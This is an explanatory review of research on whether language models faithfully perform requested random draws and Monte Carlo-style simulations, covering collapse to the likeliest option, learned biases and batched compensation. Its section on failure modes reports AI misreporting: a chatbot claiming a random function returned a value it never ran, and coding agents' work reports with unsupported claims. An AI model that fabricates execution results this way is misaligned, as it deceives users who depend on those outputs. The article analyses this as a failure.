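# Whether language models carry out the random simulations they are asked to run

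## What a requested stochastic simulation involves

A stochastic simulation repeatedly draws random outcomes under stated rules and inputs and reports the results. Engineers, planners and physicists use it when a system has too many uncertain parts for a simple formula. They draw a random value for each part, work out what follows, record the result, and repeat the process, often thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a certain way estimates the probability of that outcome. Monte Carlo methods are the best-known family of such procedures.

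Many people now ask a language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to run simulations that used to require a program. They might ask it to flip a coin, pick from a list with given odds, answer as a hundred survey respondents, or simulate how a plan could unfold under uncertainty. The reply usually looks like the output of a simulation, but it is one only if the model produced it by faithful execution. This means the model followed the requested procedure using the requested inputs, so that its answers have the distribution the procedure would give.

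A manager might ask a model to simulate a project of ten tasks and say how often it fails. Each task has a 30% chance of delay, independently of the others, and the project fails if five or more are late. The simulation is easy to check because the failure rate can be calculated exactly. The probability of exactly k late tasks is C(10,k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of ten. Adding these probabilities for k from five to ten gives 0.150, so a faithful simulation should show failure in about 15% of runs.

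### Random tokens and random outcomes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the software around the model draws one token according to them. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual conversion formula, the softmax, in which the probability of token i is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% when T is 1, raising T to 2 makes them 75% and 25%, and lowering it to 0.5 makes them roughly 99% and 1%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

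The draw is random, so repeated requests can bring different answers. Foster (2026) observes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that this makes language models look well suited to randomising at first glance. But the draw follows the token probabilities, and nothing makes those match the probabilities in the request. For a task to come out late 30% of the time, the model would have to put a probability of 0.30 on the token for "late" at the step where it gives the answer. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) examined these probabilities directly. When they asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, the token "Heads" had a probability of 0.998 or more, and every sample came up heads even though the software was drawing at random.

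Raising the temperature, T, flattens any distribution in principle, but it offers little practical help here. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 between the two highest scores on some requests. A 70/30 split requires the gap divided by T to equal the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, which is about 0.85, so T would have to be near 17. The interface they used allowed at most 2. Raising that limit wouldn't help much, because the gap differs from request to request and temperature also flattens the probabilities of all the other tokens in the reply.

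Another complication is that the software draws tokens rather than the outcomes the person wants. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, and that the link between tokens and outcomes is even less direct when the outcome is a number from a bell curve. Many models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and that text may determine the outcome well before the software draws the answer's token.

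In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the target distribution (the probabilities that the request assigns to each outcome) from the token probabilities at each step and the frequencies that result. They asked models for long lists of numbers with stated odds. Some models, including Qwen-2.5, put nearly all the probability on a single token at every step, but the favoured token changed along the list and the overall frequencies came out roughly right. When a model is asked for only one outcome in a fresh conversation, there are no later entries to balance it.

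### The five parts

A simulation needs a source of randomness. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) defines a probabilistic simulation as a deterministic machine that can read a tape of independent fair coin flips, so all the randomness comes from the tape. Ordinary software replaces the tape with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose outputs look random but are fixed by a starting number, the seed. The ten-task project needs ten independent draws per run, meaning that no draw's probabilities depend on earlier outcomes. A language model without tools has no such source to read. The sampling software uses a random number to pick each token, but the model receives only the token.

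The next step is to convert the random number to the target distribution. Given a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a task is late if u is below 0.30 and on time otherwise. The same method works for longer lists. In an example from Gu, De and colleagues, a model is given the number 0.639 and asked to choose evenly among seven colours. It cuts the interval into seven equal parts, and the number lands in the fifth, purple. This step involves no further chance, so any mistake in it is one of reasoning or arithmetic. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) prints a response that gets the conversion right but has no random source. Llama-3.1, asked for a 1 with probability 0.75, correctly split the interval at 0.75. It then said it would choose a number in the first part, and answered 1.

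The simulation must also update its state, meaning whatever it has to remember during a run. For the manager's project, the state is a count of late tasks. In a more complex plan, late foundations might raise the chance of a late roof from 30% to 60%, and the draw for the roof would have to use the new figure. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) defines this ability precisely for simulated software environments. The model receives the current state, an action and the code that implements the action, and must predict the next state and the feedback. Running the code gives the correct answer. The environments are deterministic once inputs such as the clock time are fixed, so errors show how well the model tracks state, not how well it handles randomness.

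Aggregation turns many runs into one estimate. If 1,500 of 10,000 runs have five or more late tasks, the estimated failure rate is 15%. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to aggregate takes more care, because a wrong procedure can still produce a good average. Comparing a faithful simulation of the project with two shortcuts shows this.

| Procedure | Average number of late tasks | Chance that a given task is late | Project failure rate |
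|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent draws at 30% | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| Likeliest outcome for every task | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly three late tasks per run, placed at random | 3 | 30% | 0% |

If a model picks the most likely outcome for every task, no task is ever late, and the error is obvious. If it puts exactly three delays in every run, the error is harder to notice, because the average number of delays is right and so is how often each task is late. But the number of delays no longer varies between runs, and the project fails only in runs with more delays than average. Independent draws would give exactly three delays in only about 27% of runs.

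Language models take something close to this second shortcut. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models for ten answers in a single response, each to be "1" with probability 15%. Independent draws would yield exactly one "1" about 35% of the time. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" much more often than that, as if each batch of ten had to be representative.

The last part of a requested simulation is the report. "The project failed in 15% of 10,000 runs" describes both the project and the work supposedly done to simulate it. Either description can be false while the other is true. A model might run the simulation properly but misstate the result, or it might compute the binomial sum, get 15%, and present the figure as the outcome of runs that never took place. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined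 435 reports that AI agents wrote about their own programming work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support. Those agents were mostly not running simulations, so the figure can't be applied to simulation reports, but it is a reason to check the report separately from the work.

### Measuring the match

Total variation distance (TV) is the usual measure of the distance between two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose option A with probability 70% and option B with probability 30%, and it returned A in all 200 calls. The frequencies of A and B each differ from the requested probabilities by 0.30, so the TV is half of 0.60, or 0.30.

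The total variation distance depends on which outcomes one compares. For the plan with exactly three delays per run, it is 0 for a single task, 0.15 for whether the project fails, and 0.73 for the number of late tasks, so checking only single tasks would not reveal the discrepancy.

Even a faithful simulation differs somewhat from its target after a limited number of runs, so researchers add statistical tests. A chi-square test compares the observed count in each category with the count expected under the target distribution. For continuous quantities, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of results below each value with the expected share and takes the largest gap. Both tests give a p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least that large if the draws came from the target.

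*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) gives a formal account, called causal abstractive simulation, of when a simulation succeeds. An observer has a causal model of the thing to be simulated, including how likely its starting conditions are. The observer also has ways of putting the request to the simulator and a rule for reading the simulator's outputs as outcomes. The simulation succeeds for that observer if the outputs, read by this rule, have the same distribution as the observer's model. It succeeds approximately if the distance between the two distributions is below a chosen threshold.

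Simmons's example is a simulation of a fair coin, which starts in a heads-causing or a tails-causing state with equal probability. The observer uses one of three prompts ("flip a coin", "toss a coin", "simulate a coin") and reads the token "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails. A language model that gives each token a probability of 0.5, combined with random sampling, passes exactly. Simmons also considers token probabilities of 51% and 49%. Software that always picks the likelier token then produces only heads, a TV of 0.500, while random sampling from the same model gives a TV of about 0.01. Probabilities of 90% and 10% fail even with random sampling. A model that answers "H" and "T" in exactly equal proportion also fails if the observer's rule does not cover those tokens, though this is arguably the observer's fault.

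How much the definition requires depends on the observer's model. If the manager's model contains only "fails" and "succeeds", a single draw with a 15% chance of failure satisfies the definition without simulating any tasks. A model that includes the ten tasks rules this out. Changing the inputs can also expose the shortcut. If each task has a 40% chance of delay, the true failure rate is about 37%, so an observer can detect a procedure that still produces failures 15% of the time. Simmons's framework allows such interventions, though the coin example doesn't use them.

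### Four ways to fail

Most-likely-option collapse means that a model returns the option with the highest stated probability nearly every time, rather than in proportion to that probability. Yang and Zhang asked for a "1" with probability 49% and a "0" otherwise, and got "0" almost every time. In the manager's project, this is the shortcut in which no task is late.

A model may instead fall back on its prior, meaning the answers it tends to give because of its training, before the request's own numbers are applied. Gu, De and colleagues found that models asked to choose evenly among numbers favour some of them, such as 7 and 42. A model that returned late tasks 60% of the time because projects in its training text usually overrun would be making the same error. Swapping the stated probabilities distinguishes this error from collapse. When Jang and colleagues changed 70/30 to 30/70, the model's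 constant answer moved from A to B, so the answer did depend on the request's numbers, but far too strongly. If the model had only been following a preference, its answer would have stayed at A. The same model can show both errors. In Yang and Zhang's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" at even odds, but stopped answering "sun" when the stated probability of "sun" was set to 49%.

Ignoring supplied inputs is a failure of the state update. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a record in which a task was listed as "in progress" and a command to mark it completed. The model predicted an error message saying that the task was already complete. They suspect that general knowledge of task-management software overrode the record, so the cause may resemble that of a model's preference for certain numbers. But here the model contradicts a stated fact, and no random draw is involved.

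Finally, a model may report a run that never happened, which is called fabricated execution. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a chatbot to call a random function for the moves of a rook in a chess-like game. The chatbot replied, "The random function returned the number 3", although it had no tools and could not call a function. When the user pressed the point, it said the numbers had been hypothetical examples. A fabricated result can still be valid, since 3 is a number between 1 and 8, and a claimed failure rate of 15% for the manager's project would also be correct. Checking whether a run took place therefore requires an execution record, which is a log of code, inputs, seeds and outputs made by the surrounding software rather than the model.

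## Drawing a single outcome with stated probabilities

A simulation starts with a random draw, so the most basic test of a language model is to ask it for one. A researcher states the options and their probabilities, asks for one outcome, and repeats the request in hundreds of fresh conversations, so that the model's earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the frequencies still differ from the stated probabilities by more than chance would explain, the cause is how the model answers that request. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin started this line of work in 2023 with *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, in which models favoured certain numbers and failed to reproduce the requested distributions.

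### Unequal odds

The simplest case has two options. Yang and Zhang's prompt asked for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise, and they sent it 100 times for each value of p. At p = 0.45, a faithful sampler would return about 45 ones, give or take five. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only two ones. Its share of ones was close to 0 when p was below 0.5 and close to 1 when p was above 0.5. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest value the interface allowed, did not remove this jump. Seven other models showed the same pattern.

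If a model always returns the likelier of two options, its total variation distance from the target equals the probability of the other option. The distance is 0.01 for odds of 99 to 1 and 0.49 for odds of 51 to 49, so a test that used only lopsided odds would make the model look accurate. Even an error of 0.01 matters in some simulations, because an accident with a stated probability of 1% would never occur, however many runs the user asked for.

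If a model always picks the likelier outcome, a small change in a probability near 50% can reverse every answer. Suppose the manager from the earlier example raises each task's chance of delay from 49% to 51%. The true chance that the project fails rises from about 60% to about 65%, but the model would go from no late tasks to ten in every run, so its failure rate would jump from 0% to 100%. Raising the chance of delay from 10% to 45% would not change any of the model's answers.

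Foster ran a more careful version of this test in November 2026, asking the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. The test used nine probabilities: one half and four complementary pairs, ranging from one third and two thirds to 1% and 99%. A model might favor J, or whichever letter comes first, and this bias could look like randomness or hide a real response to the stated probabilities. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigning the stated probability to each letter in turn, and listing the letters in both orders.

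Three of the six models have publicly available weights: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster ran them on local hardware, with and without reasoning, and collected 480 answers per probability in each mode. These models had to reply with a single letter when reasoning was off, and wrote out their reasoning before answering when it was on. Foster ran the other three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their developers' interfaces with reasoning on, and collected 120 answers per probability. None of the models had a random number tool in this part of the experiment.

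The table shows how often each model chose the less likely letter, averaged over the eight unequal probabilities, and how often it chose the letter named in the instruction when the odds were even.

| Model | Reasoning | Less likely letter, unequal odds | Named letter, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draws | – | 17% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 0% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 0% | 70% |
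| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | on | 0% | 77% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | off | 38% | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | on | 1% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 0% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | on | 0.6% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | on | 0% | 51% |

Without reasoning, the three open-weight models behaved quite differently. Gemma 4 collapsed completely. Nemotron favoured whichever letter the instruction named, choosing it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1/100. Qwen3.8 looks almost right in the table, but only on average. It chose a letter with a stated probability of 1/100 about 18% of the time, and when the named letter had a probability of 2/3, it chose the other letter only 11% of the time instead of 33%.

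Reasoning removed nearly all of this variety, and all six models chose the likelier letter in almost every reply. For Qwen3.8, the average gap between stated and observed probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. A model that always chose the likelier letter and split its answers evenly at even odds would have an average gap of 15.4 points. Qwen3.8's gap was larger because, at even odds, it also chose the named letter more often than the other.

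Reasoning did little to help, even though the models often imagined a random draw. Foster searched the reasoning text for phrases such as a die landing on a number, and found an imagined result of this kind in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 64% of Gemma 4's. These imagined draws almost always favoured the likelier letter, since at unequal odds Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter and Nemotron did so in only 46 of 3,840 replies. In addition, 88% of Nemotron's replies and 68% of Qwen3.8's contained a statement that the model could not produce a random outcome. These keyword searches are rough, and what a model wrote may not be what determined its answer.

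Foster also varied the temperature of the three open-weight models with reasoning off. Higher temperatures made Qwen3.8's answers less extreme, but at every temperature, each model still missed at least five of the nine target probabilities by a statistically significant margin.

The three commercial models in this experiment come from their developers' smaller, cheaper tiers, not their strongest. The price difference between tiers can be large. When Real Python, a programming site, ran its own benchmark on OpenAI's models, the run cost $0.004 with GPT-6 Luna and $0.07 with GPT-6 Sol. Foster's results therefore don't show how the largest current models would do.

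### Equal odds

A model's habit of favoring certain options is easiest to see when all options are equally likely. The model then has no most likely option to return, and breaking the tie at random would match the stated probabilities.

Yang and Zhang gave models 11 pairs of words, with a stated probability of 50% for each word, and tested each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon", "human" over "alien" and "1" over "0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "moon", so models do not all share the same preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose a given word about 13 percentage points more often when it came first, and Qwen 3 mostly chose the first word, whatever it was.

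An overall share of 50% can hide a strong preference for a position. In Foster's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named letter in 51% of its answers at even odds, but the share was 35% when that letter came first and 67% when it came second. The model chose the second letter about two-thirds of the time, and the average was close to even only because Foster listed the letters in both orders equally often. A user who always wrote "heads or tails" in the same order would get biased results.

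Gu, De and colleagues gave models more options, asking for one value from a set, a range or a bell curve, and repeated each request in 1,024 independent calls. For the digits 0 to 9, a chi-square test gave p-values below 10^−300 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 10^−235 for Qwen3-32B. The largest p-value in this set of tests was about 10^−42, for Gemini 3 Pro on the bell curve. The draws clearly don't follow their targets, but with 1,024 calls even a moderate bias gives a tiny p-value, so p-values are a poor guide to the size of the error and frequencies are more informative. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick one of four servers, A to D, with equal probability, it picked C in 70% of the calls and B in almost all the rest, a total variation distance of about 0.50 from the requested distribution.

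The order of a list can affect a model's choice more than the words on it. Given "left, right, up, down, fire", a model favoured "up", the third item. When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right", the third and fourth items. The model seems to have favoured the middle of the list.

Changing the sampling settings didn't help. Gu, De and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and several rules that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. The p-values for the digits stayed near zero, and the highest for the bell curve was 7 × 10^−8, at a temperature of 1.8. At temperatures up to 10, the models still failed and often didn't give a number where the prompt had asked for one. Switching off reasoning made Qwen3-8B worse, and it returned 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

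All these experiments estimate probabilities by counting answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) instead calculated them for 18 families of open-weight models. The prompt asks only for a random integer between 1 and N. To find the probability of the answer 17, Ansari multiplied together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model then stops. Without this last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include answers that merely begin with 1, such as 17. Ansari then divided each result by the total for all integers from 1 to N. This gives the model's distribution over valid answers, with no sampling error for the spellings that Ansari scored.

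Instruction-tuned models share some favourite numbers in short ranges. Ansari tested 33 combinations of model and prompt format. When the range was 1 to 5, the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of the combinations, and when it was 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of them. There was no common favourite for 1 to 100, although 42 was the most likely answer more often than any other number. At that range, the models gave multiples of ten at most 12% of the probability they would have in a uniform draw, and almost never returned 1 or 100. They also typically put about twice as much probability on odd numbers as on even ones, even after Ansari excluded each model's favourite number, the multiples of 5 and the two ends of the range. In one extreme case, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimals, when the range was 1 to 30 and the reply already began with "Answer:".

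People also favour certain numbers, but less strongly. Ansari cites surveys by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, among others, in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. At the larger ranges, the models' favourite numbers differ from people's, so copying human choices can explain only part of the pattern.

The language of the request can also change the result. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 split simulated coin tosses 54 to 46 when prompted in Chinese, but strongly favoured one side in French and Spanish. In the same paper, however, most models spread their answers almost evenly when asked for a random four-digit PIN. Lottery tickets also have a huge number of possible values, but *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) rejects the hypothesis that models draw tickets of six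 numbers out of 49 uniformly. Two of the six systems tested had the same most common ticket. The paper also notes that a biased process can still be random. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time is unpredictable on any one toss, but unsuitable for a simulation that needs a fair coin.

### Other distributions

Simulations also need waiting times, counts and measurement errors, which follow distributions with many possible values. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 standard distributions, ranging from a coin flip with a 70% chance of giving 1 to the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common. In the single-draw part, each model received 1,000 separate requests per distribution for "exactly ONE random number". A model passed a distribution if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.01.

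Ten of the 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, passed none of the 15. Llama 4 Scout passed one, the 70% coin. On that coin, six models had an error of just over 0.3, which is what a model gets by answering 1 every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 came closer to passing, with errors of 0.12 and 0.18. Collapse on a two-way choice is thus very common, even at a temperature of 1, but not universal.

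When models are asked for a measurement, collapse appears as too little variation. Zhao and colleagues asked five models for people's heights from a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were reasonable, between 169 and 174 cm, but the standard deviations were only 0.7 to 6.7 cm, and at the low end the heights were nearly identical.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, with 448 problems based on 40 distributions. Some problems name the distribution, while others describe a situation, such as an inspection of six components with different chances of failure, and leave the model to work out the distribution. The problems also include short Python programs whose output the model must imitate, lists to shuffle, and computing scenarios such as programs competing for the same resource.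 Each model answers each problem in 100 independent calls, normally at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning off. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares these answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution, and the score is the share of problems on which the test doesn't reject the model's answers.

| Model | Problems passed with 2 answers | Problems passed with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 95% | 33% |
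| GPT-4o | 97% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 5% |

Nemotron 3 Super scored highest of the 20 models. Python's random number generator passes every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the problems when judged on two answers but only 5% when judged on a hundred, so one can learn little from a few plausible answers. Model size did not predict performance. The small Qwen3.5 2B outscored GPT-5.4, while the far larger Qwen3.5 397B passed only 3%.

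GPT-4o passed nearly a quarter of the problems here, after failing all 15 distributions in Zhao and colleagues' single-draw test. Much of the difference could come from how strict the two tests were. With the sample sizes and threshold that Zhao and colleagues used, a model fails the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test once its largest gap from the target reaches about 7 percentage points. Abaskohi and colleagues drew fewer samples and rejected only p-values below 0.0001, so a model could pass with a gap of up to about 22 points. For example, a model that gave the same answer 100 times would pass a problem in which that answer has an 80% probability. Even on this more lenient test, every model failed about two-thirds of the problems or more.

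Some problems, however, don't clearly call for a random draw. For a question about "one possible" number of failed components, the most likely number is a reasonable answer. The request to choose a letter with probability 1/4 is unambiguous, so Foster's results are stronger evidence that models fail to carry out an explicit instruction.

The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on the effect of reasoning. When Abaskohi and colleagues turned reasoning on for four models, scores on the text and code problems rose by up to 3.5 percentage points and never fell, whereas in Foster's task it made the answers more deterministic. This could be because many of the benchmark's problems require the model to work out the distribution first, which reasoning can help with, while Foster's prompts state the probabilities and leave only the draw. In the benchmark, temperature made a larger difference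 than reasoning did. Nemotron 3 Super passed about 40% of the text and code problems at a temperature of 1.2 and 5% at 0.1, but no setting came close to faithful sampling.

None of these studies tested the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered at the end of 2026. The strongest models with single-draw results in them are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all four failed badly. Larger and newer models have not done consistently better so far, so there is little reason to assume that the flagships have solved the problem.

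### Collapse or the model's own preferences

In most of the two-option results, the model returns the option with the higher stated probability, or, if the options tie, the one its training favors. These are different failures. At unequal odds, the model usually does use the stated probabilities, but it picks the likelier option instead of sampling. People often describe both failures by saying that the model ignores the stated probabilities and answers from its training, which is usually wrong when the odds are unequal.

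When the stated probabilities are unequal, the model's answer depends on which is larger but not on their sizes. Foster gave the high probability to each letter of a pair in turn, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter in all 960 of their replies, whichever letter it was and wherever it stood in the list. In Yang and Zhang's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the word with the 49% probability in all 11 pairs, so the result wasn't specific to "sun". Because a difference of two percentage points was enough to override a preference for a particular word, that preference doesn't explain the model's answers at unequal odds.

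When the stated probabilities are equal, they give the model no reason to choose one option over another. The model still replaces the uniform distribution with its own, in which certain numbers, words and positions are more likely. This is the substitution of a prior in the strict sense. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 had to choose one of seven coat colours with equal probability and chose green 98% of the time, though nothing in the request pointed to green.

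A model that collapses returns the likeliest option, so one can predict its answer from the request alone. Predicting the answer of a model that falls back on its prior requires knowing the model, and the request helps little. When a user varies the inputs to test a plan, a collapsed simulation gives the same result until another option becomes the likeliest and then changes completely, while a simulation that runs on the model's prior doesn't change at all.

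Results can be ambiguous when a test isn't repeated with the stated probabilities swapped. Zhao and colleagues asked five models to give a person's gender, with a probability of 50.5% for female and 49.5% for male. Four of the five answered "female" at least 97% of the time. This looks like collapse onto the more probable answer, even though the difference was only one percentage point, but it could equally be a preference for describing women. The researchers didn't swap the two figures, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

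Some results don't fit either description well. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose the letter named in Foster's instruction 56% of the time when that letter's stated probability was 1/100 and 89% when it was 99/100, so both the stated probability and a preference for the named letter affected its answers. Yang and Zhang tested three options, asking five models for "0", "1" or "2" with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. A model that collapsed would always answer "0", but the share of zeros ranged from none to all across the models. The researchers suspect a bias against "0" itself or against the option that came last in the prompt.

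When the draw is part of a longer piece of writing, a model's preferences can override unequal odds altogether. Zhao and colleagues asked for a description of a person in a coat, with gender, ethnicity, height and colour all drawn from stated distributions. GPT-4o described an Asian person in 33.5% of its texts, against a target of 6.5%, and never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. If it had collapsed to the most likely option, it would have described a white person every time, but it did so in 42% of its texts, against a target of 57.5%. The pattern of collapse at unequal odds and preferences at equal odds therefore holds best for short answers with two options, especially for models that reason before they reply.

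## Drawing many outcomes in one response or with past draws in view

A model can compensate for its earlier draws when it gives many outcomes in one response (a batched request) or when the software adds a record of past draws to each new request. It can't do this when it gives only one outcome per conversation, with no such record. Compensating usually moves the overall frequencies closer to the target distribution, because the model can answer "1" after a series of zeros. But it also makes the draws depend on each other, and most simulations need independent draws as well as the right frequencies.

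### Making up for earlier answers

Yang and Zhang repeated their test with two, three and ten answers per response. When they asked for two, the first answer was almost always the likelier option, as in single-draw requests, and the second offset the first. With a stated probability of 49% for "1", the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Just above 50%, the order reversed. In both cases about half of the answers were ones, which is close to the target, but the whole response was predictable.

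The researchers scored the match by the area between the requested and observed shares of ones, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 means always choosing the likelier option. Averaged over all the answers in a response, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. A model with no randomness at all could do about as well, so the improvement need not mean more faithful sampling. A model that always returned the whole number of ones nearest to the requested share would score 1/n with n answers, or 0.50, 0.33 and 0.10. The tenth answer on its own was still far from the requested probability, so a user can't get a faithful draw by throwing away the first nine.

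The number of ones also varies too little from one response to the next. With a stated probability of 45%, ten independent draws would give totals ranging from about one to eight across 1,000 responses, but each model returned a few totals far too often. When the probability was 15%, Qwen 3 barely compensated, giving no ones in 98.8% of its responses, compared with about 20% expected from independent draws.

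Foster isolated the effect of seeing past draws. Each model made ten choices in a row between two letters, with reasoning on and a separate request for each choice. The requests listed the model's previous choices in only one of two versions. The table shows how often the models chose the letter named in the instruction at even odds, and how often they chose the less likely letter at unequal odds. These runs are separate from the single-draw test, so the shares for the version without previous choices differ from the earlier ones.

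| Model | Named letter, even odds, no record | Named letter, even odds, with record | Less likely letter, unequal odds, with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draws | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% | 2% |

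At even odds, the record brought five of the six models close to 50%. They reached that share by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive choices, where a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48. The three commercial models were less rigid, but their share of the named letter still varied between sequences only a fifth to a third as much as it would with independent draws. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched in only 41% of consecutive choices and chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 sequences.

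Seeing past draws helped much less at unequal odds, where simple alternation gives the wrong frequencies. The commercial models and Nemotron still chose the more likely letter almost every time. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead kept close to a fixed count. When the named letter had a probability of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Random draws would do so in about 12. But over all the unequal probabilities, both models chose the less likely letter only about half as often as they should have, and almost never as the first choice in a sequence.

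In a simulation, such quotas would hide risk in the same way as exactly three delays per run did in the ten-task project.

### Long lists of numbers

Longer sequences show other kinds of dependence. Gu, De and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9, one at a time, and included all its previous digits in each request. The frequencies were reasonably close to uniform, but the model tended to avoid values near those it had given in the last ten or so draws. When the request included only the latest digit, the results were much worse, and the model mostly jumped back and forth between low digits (1 and 2) and 7.

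The researchers also asked for 1,024 values in a single response, but the models often returned too many or too few. Some lists of digits had roughly uniform frequencies, but in one case the values repeated every ten places. If the repeated block contains each digit once, the frequencies are almost perfect even though every value after the first ten is predictable. Across many lists, the first and second values didn't follow the target distribution, and lists meant to follow a bell curve always began within a very narrow range.

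Models generally did poorly at drawing from bell curves, both in long lists and when they could see their full history of draws. A likely reason is that bell curves are harder to balance. A model can balance ten digits by using each about equally often, but for a bell curve it would have to track how many values have fallen in each part of a continuous range, including the rare values in the tails.

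Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between simple and complex distributions. In the batched part of their study, the same 11 models had to produce 1,000 values in one response for each of the 15 distributions. Six models passed the test for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 passed for the bell curve. No model passed when each value had to be the number of heads in ten fair coin flips. GPT-4o did best, passing 40% of the distributions, and the median model passed 7%. These pass rates are poor, but better than the near-total failure in the single-draw test.

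To explain the results, the researchers propose that a model can use the values it has already written to correct its frequencies early in a list, but that small deviations accumulate as the list grows and eventually outweigh the correction. To check this, they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 values. Beyond about 1,000 values, the distance from the target distribution grew, whereas for a faithful sampler it would shrink. Two models and two distributions are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the result suggests that asking for a longer list is not a reliable way to get closer to the target.

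Even the lists that passed may not have been random. The tests in this study compare how often values occur and ignore their order, so a list that was sorted or repeated a short pattern could still pass. They also reject lists only for being too far from the target, so a list that matched it too closely to be random would pass too.

### Coin flips by models and by people

Psychologists have long documented that when people make up sequences of coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often, avoid long runs and keep the totals too even. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, tested whether language models make the same errors. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to flip 20 coins at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and compared the results with a fair coin and with published data on people.

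The models made all of these errors, usually in a stronger form. A window of eight flips has seven places where the result can change, and a fair coin changes at 3.5 of them on average. People change about 60% of the time, or 4.2 times per window. Most of the models changed about five times, even at higher temperatures, and at a temperature of zero GPT-4 often just alternated heads and tails. Three heads in a row almost never occurred. Over 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% for people.

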